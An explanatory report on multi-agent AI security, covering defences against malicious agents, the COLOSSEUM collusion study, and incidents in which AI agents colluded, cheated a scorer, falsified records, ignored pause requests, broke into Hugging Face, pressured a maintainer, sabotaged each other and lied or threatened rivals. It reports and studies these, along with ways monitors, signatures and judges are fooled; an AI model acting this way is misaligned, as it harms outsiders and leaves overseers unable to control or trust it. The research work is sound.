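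Mallick and colleagues therefore added an output check. After each reported success, a language model reads the task, instruction, inputs and result, and judges whether the result satisfies the instruction. If it does not, the check changes the reported success to a failure and sends the planner reasons from the same fixed list. A malicious agent might cause the checker to give a wrong verdict, but the planner would still receive only what the agent could have reported itself.

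The check raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% with Sol and 87.0% with Terra to 96.8% in both cases, so successful attacks fell from about 13% to 3.2%. The starting figures are lower than the 92.3% and 88.0% in the main results because the malicious agent always reported success in this test, which works better against Kaer. In the main test, it chose whether to report success or failure, and presumably wasted some attempts on failure reports. Comparing 96.8% with the main results would therefore understate the improvement.

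Most of the remaining successes may be fairly harmless. In these cases, the checker rejected the malicious agent's result, and the planner gave the subtask to another capable agent, which happened to be the one the attacker had named. This counts as a success, although it also takes work away from the malicious agent.

The check did not noticeably change completion of honest tasks with the GPT models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised completion from 29 to 38 of 70 runs, because that model's agents often reported faulty work as successful. The check needs another model call after every reported success. It also relies on a model recognising a wrong answer, which is harder when the task has no clear test.

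### Signed messages and limited tools

Other defences focus on where messages come from and what agents can do. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026), Paul and Nandy tested four defences on a six-agent team that analyses financial documents. The attacker controls material that the agents read but does not control any agent. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 malicious texts for each of 14 kinds of attack, tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (all now old), and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

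| Measure | How it works | Effect on its main target |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its sources | Attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8% |
| Filtering | A program checks the format and length of each message and looks for planted instructions | Attacks through tool results fell from 43% to 9.5% |
| Limited tool access | Each agent can use only the tools for its role | No observed attempt to use a forbidden tool succeeded |
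| Monitoring | A separate agent looks for unexpected recipients or sequences of messages | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination fell from 28% to 4.5% |

Paul and Nandy report that all four together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results for the separate categories imply an average of about 3.2%, but the reduction is large either way. This reduction is not comparable with Kaer's results, because Kaer faced an attacker inside the team.

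The measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger drawback. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, so if its errors were independent, about 29% of jobs with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy do not report how many legitimate tasks the protected team completed.

The average success rate of attacks through signed messages, 2.8%, is also surprisingly low. According to the paper, signatures prevent three of the four kinds of message attack. The fourth, which buries the recipient's instructions under very long replies, succeeded 28% of the time. If signatures had no effect on it, the average across the four kinds would be at least 7%.

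A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. The malicious file reader in Mallick and colleagues' test could sign its false reports with a valid key, and so could an honest agent misled by a planted document. Limiting tool access helps against both kinds of attacker because it does not depend on trusting the sender. It would stop the invoice team's coder from deleting the payment database, but not from writing a program that skips one supplier.

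Proof of identity might make misplaced trust worse. Mao and colleagues tested the model MiniMax M3 with software that certified each subordinate's displayed identity as genuine. Their final harm score, where higher is worse, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 with OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 with the agent software Pi, and barely changed with OpenClaw. Hiding identities improved most of their other measures but reduced final harm only with OpenClaw.

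## Groups of agents that pursue a goal of their own

The malicious file reader in the previous section worked alone, but agents in a team can also work together towards a goal their users never set, and may do so without an attacker. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls it collusion when a subgroup coordinates to steer the team away from its intended objective. The paper presents a framework for measuring collusion and tests 19 models, comparing what agents wrote to each other with what they did.

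### Scoring a joint choice

To measure collusion, researchers need to know what the team should have done. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use tasks that can be written as distributed constraint optimization problems. Each agent controls one or more variables, such as which job it takes, and picks a value for each from a fixed list. A function, F_n, scores the joint choice by adding up smaller functions, each of which may depend on only some of the variables. The agents discuss their options over several rounds and then act, so a program can easily calculate what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently.

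Suppose agents A, B and C can each take one of three tasks. X is worth 6 points, Y is worth 4 and Z is worth 1 if anyone does them, and a second agent on the same task adds nothing. By covering all three, the team can earn 11. If A takes X while B and C both choose Z, the team earns 7. Measured against the best possible score, its regret is

F_n(best choice) − F_n(actual choice) = 11 − 7 = 4.

The amount of regret does not show what caused it, because B and C would produce the same 4 points if each honestly thought the other was doing Y. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare a team with a normal team given the same tasks, so that ordinary mistakes add to the regret of both.

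Agents may also care about the team's goal and a hidden one at the same time. If F_c scores the hidden goal, the mixed objective is

(1 − λ)F_n + λF_c,

where λ = 0 describes a loyal agent and λ = 1 describes one that ignores the team. Suppose B and C value their own plan at 6 and the proper one at 0. The proper plan is then worth 11(1 − λ) to them, and their own is worth 7(1 − λ) + 6λ. They defect once λ exceeds 0.4. More generally, if defecting costs the team *L* points and gains the group *G* points by its own standard, the group defects when

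λ > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If B and C valued their plan at only 1, λ would have to exceed 0.8. Here λ only describes how strongly an agent's behaviour favours the group; no agent calculates it. Nakamura and colleagues call collusion "unprompted" when the agents' instructions contain no hidden goal but the agents behave as if λ were above zero.

A coalition can also benefit itself without lowering the team's total. To detect this, the framework calculates each agent's regret, the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members.

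Suppose each agent earns the value of its task, and two agents on the same task split it. If B takes X, C takes Y and A is left with Z, the team earns the full 11 points and has no regret. But A earns 1 point and could have earned 3 by sharing X, so its regret is 2. B and C have no regret, which gives them an advantage of 2. In the earlier case, where B and C both chose Z, each earned half a point and could have earned 4 from Y. Their advantage is −3.5, even though they defected, because the official rewards leave out the value they place on their own plan. Agents can therefore have a positive advantage without colluding, since one of them has to do Z for the team to earn all 11 points, and they can collude and still have a negative advantage.

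### Two agents with a private channel

The experiments use three kinds of task: assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies around hospitals. In the main test, two randomly chosen team members received a private channel in addition to the public one. Their instructions did not change, and nothing suggested that they should collude. In another condition, the prompt described the pair as a secret coalition that should maximize its joint reward. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares both conditions with teams that had no private channel.

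| Change from the normal team | Private channel only | Told to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If it had none and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would rise only about 1% of the time, so the instruction to collude probably changed what the agents did.

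In the appendix's tests of the averages, the judge's score rose by 0.51 with a private channel alone, clearly more than chance would explain. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there is no good evidence that the channel changed the agents' choices on average. The abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude in this test is too strong. According to the main text, the private channel mostly produced hidden collusion, in which the pair gains an advantage without suspicious messages. The averages instead support the appendix, which reports mostly suspicious messages without a gain.

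Some models may be exceptions. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with GPT-4.1 mini, and the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because the channel's effect on it already looked large, and they describe the result as exploratory. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones. Even when the pair gained, the team's overall result stayed close to normal unless the prompt told the agents to collude.

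### Ordinary coordination counted as collusion

Even the rise in the judge's score may not mean that agents colluded. The paper's example of unprompted collusion is a private message in which one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills, suggests that its partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The team's objective rewards this coordination, and few users would object if the planner and coder on the invoice team privately agreed who would write the file reader.

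The scoring instructions make such mistakes likely. On one of the three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", so a pair can move from 0 to 2 without doing anything wrong. The average rise of 0.51 is well within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose, wrote long messages and offered to fit in with others, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score did not change, mostly announced its choice of task. The judge may therefore have penalized helpful discussion.

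Nakamura and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of 36 conversations with those of three human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators' consensus about as well as an individual annotator did. Because the annotators used the same scales as the judge, this agreement is evidence that the judge applied the scales correctly, but it doesn't show that the scales distinguish collusion from coordination.

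The paper also acknowledges that the private channel gives the pair extra room to talk as well as secrecy. A fairer control would give two agents an extra channel that all the others can read. If the judge's score rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

The same ambiguity affects the main defence. A monitor read the private messages of agents that had instructions to collude and reported suspicious messages to the whole team. Across 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini, this cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. However, the monitor is instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even if it affects no one else, so it would flag the planner and coder. The paper does not measure how often the monitor interrupts loyal agents or how its reports affect the team's score.

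### Hidden goals, persuasion and topology

In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions three different goals and varied their members. Most agents manage a department, but one, the provisioner, distributes supplies to all the hospitals. The table gives the team's regret on a scale from 0 (the best possible result) to 1.

| Coalition's goal | Includes the provisioner | Departments only |
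|---|---|---|
| Gain reward without harming the team | 0.04–0.09 | Close to normal |
| Gain reward at any cost | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Harm the team at any cost | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

Normal teams also had regret of 0.04 to 0.09, so a coalition with the provisioner could usually serve itself without causing a loss that a user would notice in the team's total. Departments had fewer useful actions and often failed to reach their goals. The disloyal agent's role mattered a great deal, as it did with the faulty planners and product managers described earlier.

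The researchers also told colluding agents to persuade others using one of three tactics. In helpful misdirection, the agent presents a poor choice as good for the listener. In an authority nudge, it claims to be in charge. In a reciprocity trade, it offers a supposed favour and asks for something back. The researchers report that persuasion generally helped the coalition and that misdirection helped most consistently.

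The detailed results are less convincing. They cover three persuasion tactics on three models, all now old, in three topologies. Persuasion lowered the coalition's regret in only 13 of the 27 combinations. Misdirection and authority each lowered it in five of nine, and reciprocity in three. Misdirection was safer for the coalition because it never raised regret by more than 40%, while the other two tactics raised it up to 2.65-fold and 2.77-fold. Those large increases occurred because both colluders pursued the same attractive task and were penalized for the overlap. Each average comes from five runs that varied widely, so the ranking of the tactics could easily change with more data.

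The topology tests used false claims in the meeting task, such as that one agent was away all week. When several GPT-4.1 mini agents repeated the same claim about one victim, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The team's score changed less, since a single absence affects few meetings. When each liar picked a different victim, fewer agents believed the claims but the team scored worse. False beliefs often stayed rare in fully connected and star-shaped teams, where any two agents are at most two steps apart and can check a claim with a neighbour. Giving every agent a reliable record of the victim's availability cut acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the liars kept repeating it.

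### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents often planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, how collusive a pair's messages looked was not significantly related to how much the pair gained, even among agents instructed to collude.

To test whether colluding agents gained little because other agents had already taken the best tasks, the researchers let colluding Kimi K2 agents choose first. They still gained little, because they failed to take better options that were open to them. Telling agents to deceive and manipulate the others gave them a smaller advantage than simply telling them to maximize the coalition's reward.

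A monitor that reads only messages would therefore overstate the damage, and one that scores only actions would miss failed attempts. The agents' failure to coordinate their choices in a single-step task is reassuring, but better models or more time could change that. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did carry out its plans.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code, or flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

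OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on its own task, but some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined these messages and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

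Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

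The Colosseum experiments studied subgroups within a team, whereas these agents had no team until they formed one. Regret measures damage to a written objective, so it can completely miss damage to outsiders. These agents had no joint score from which to calculate regret, and a score based on their tasks would have left out the harm to Hugging Face.

### How far agents followed their peers

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Working credentials for Hugging Face had been on the board since 10 July, but participation stayed at about 20% until an agent showed on 11 July that it could read private files there. This timing suggests that agents joined more because they saw a method that worked than because their peers were taking part, although they learned of the method from a peer.

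Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or they were dividing it | 25 |
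| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

These labels, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail, suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit, while a minority mentioned duty or loyalty to the group. Peer influence could also affect an agent that did not name it as a reason. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

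The clearest evidence of loyalty comes from experiments that put an agent's own task at risk. For example, the group wanted to know what would happen if an agent brought down the program it was supposed to attack. An agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its own task, so it had little selfish reason to volunteer. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others that were about to run out of time. One agent agreed to take part, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent appears to have gone ahead.

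Even here, volunteers often had little to lose. Several believed that seeing their flag had already disqualified them. In the formula above, *L* can stand for the loss to the agent's own task. If *L* is close to zero, even slight concern for the group is enough to make an agent defect. An agent that thought it still had a good chance of passing could be more cautious. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own trial shortly before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

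Agents also took orders. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. After some confusion over identities, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, in which case signing gave it no protection.

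Obedience was far from complete. OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause and got in the way of one another's work. Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. In a separate case, an agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. But ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. The investigators searched all their records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

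### What the investigations leave open

Nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, so the effect of peers remains uncertain. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may then have used their peers' behaviour to justify cheating they were already inclined towards. The agents on the board were a small and unusual minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so the 90% participation rate cannot be applied to agents in general.

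OpenAI thinks that training made this behaviour more likely. It trains models to divide work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalized this habit to settings where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases, agents found improvised channels during training and were rewarded for using them. More serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the main model. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

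OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from misbehaving peers. But agents had already built a message board in May, during training. OpenAI erased a later version on 6 July when it rebuilt the service, and agents started communicating again about a day after the tests resumed. Some of these agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so they may not have come up with the idea independently. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier group had left behind to regain administrator access, so a group could help a later one even after its own agents had stopped running.

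The two organisations' accounts of the records are also hard to reconcile. Agents found ways to make their records show false results, mainly to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the agents changed. The investigators can't rule out subtler changes they missed.

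Their review had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all of their data came from 7 July or later. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

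OpenAI's preliminary tests of safeguards are encouraging. Agents compromised outside infrastructure less than 1% as often with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding product as with the basic research set-up. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These tests measured whether agents broke into systems, not whether they followed peers, and OpenAI's published results do not include how much legitimate work the safeguards would block.

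The Colosseum monitor would have had a more basic problem, because it can only be used when the channel to read is known. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to discover that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realize how important the messages were. They removed credentials and blocked known weaknesses, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to seek help.

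### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

A second case became public at almost the same time. Anderson reports that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test. The model pressured the project's maintainer. Its agents also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created.

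The case matters because it involved a different company's model. If the Hugging Face attack were the only example, the cause might be peculiar to OpenAI's training. Anderson suspects that Anthropic also trains models to work as subordinate agents, but treats this as unconfirmed. He considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case. He does not say how many agents took part or whether any of them changed course because of a peer. Using an account that another agent left behind is a form of cooperation, but it requires no persuasion or loyalty.

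### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines how agents behave when they share codebases, markets and other systems. It describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use. They watched for four hours and repeated the experiment with various Claude models.

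The news report *When AI Agents Clash* says that the agents noticed changes that interfered with their work, assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and then disabled one another's accounts. Anderson adds that agents tried to shut each other down and that some escalated to self-replicating malware.

Each agent was following its instructions, but the instructions could not all be satisfied. The agents were not colluding, and none had a secret goal. Suppose a finished program in any one of the three languages is worth 1 point to the user who asked for it and nothing to the others. The best possible total is 1. If the agents keep undoing one another's work, the total is 0 and the regret is 1, even though every agent is pursuing its assigned task. Monitoring for secret agreements would not help, but requiring agents to stop and ask a person when they find conflicting changes might.

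This case and the Hugging Face incident differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. OpenAI's agents had a place to talk and compatible goals, since a method for fooling the scorer would help them all, while Anthropic's three agents had incompatible goals and began without knowing about each other. A natural next test would give Anthropic's agents a message board from the start, to see whether they would negotiate, ask the user or fight more effectively.

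Training agents to resist their peers may also have side effects. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.
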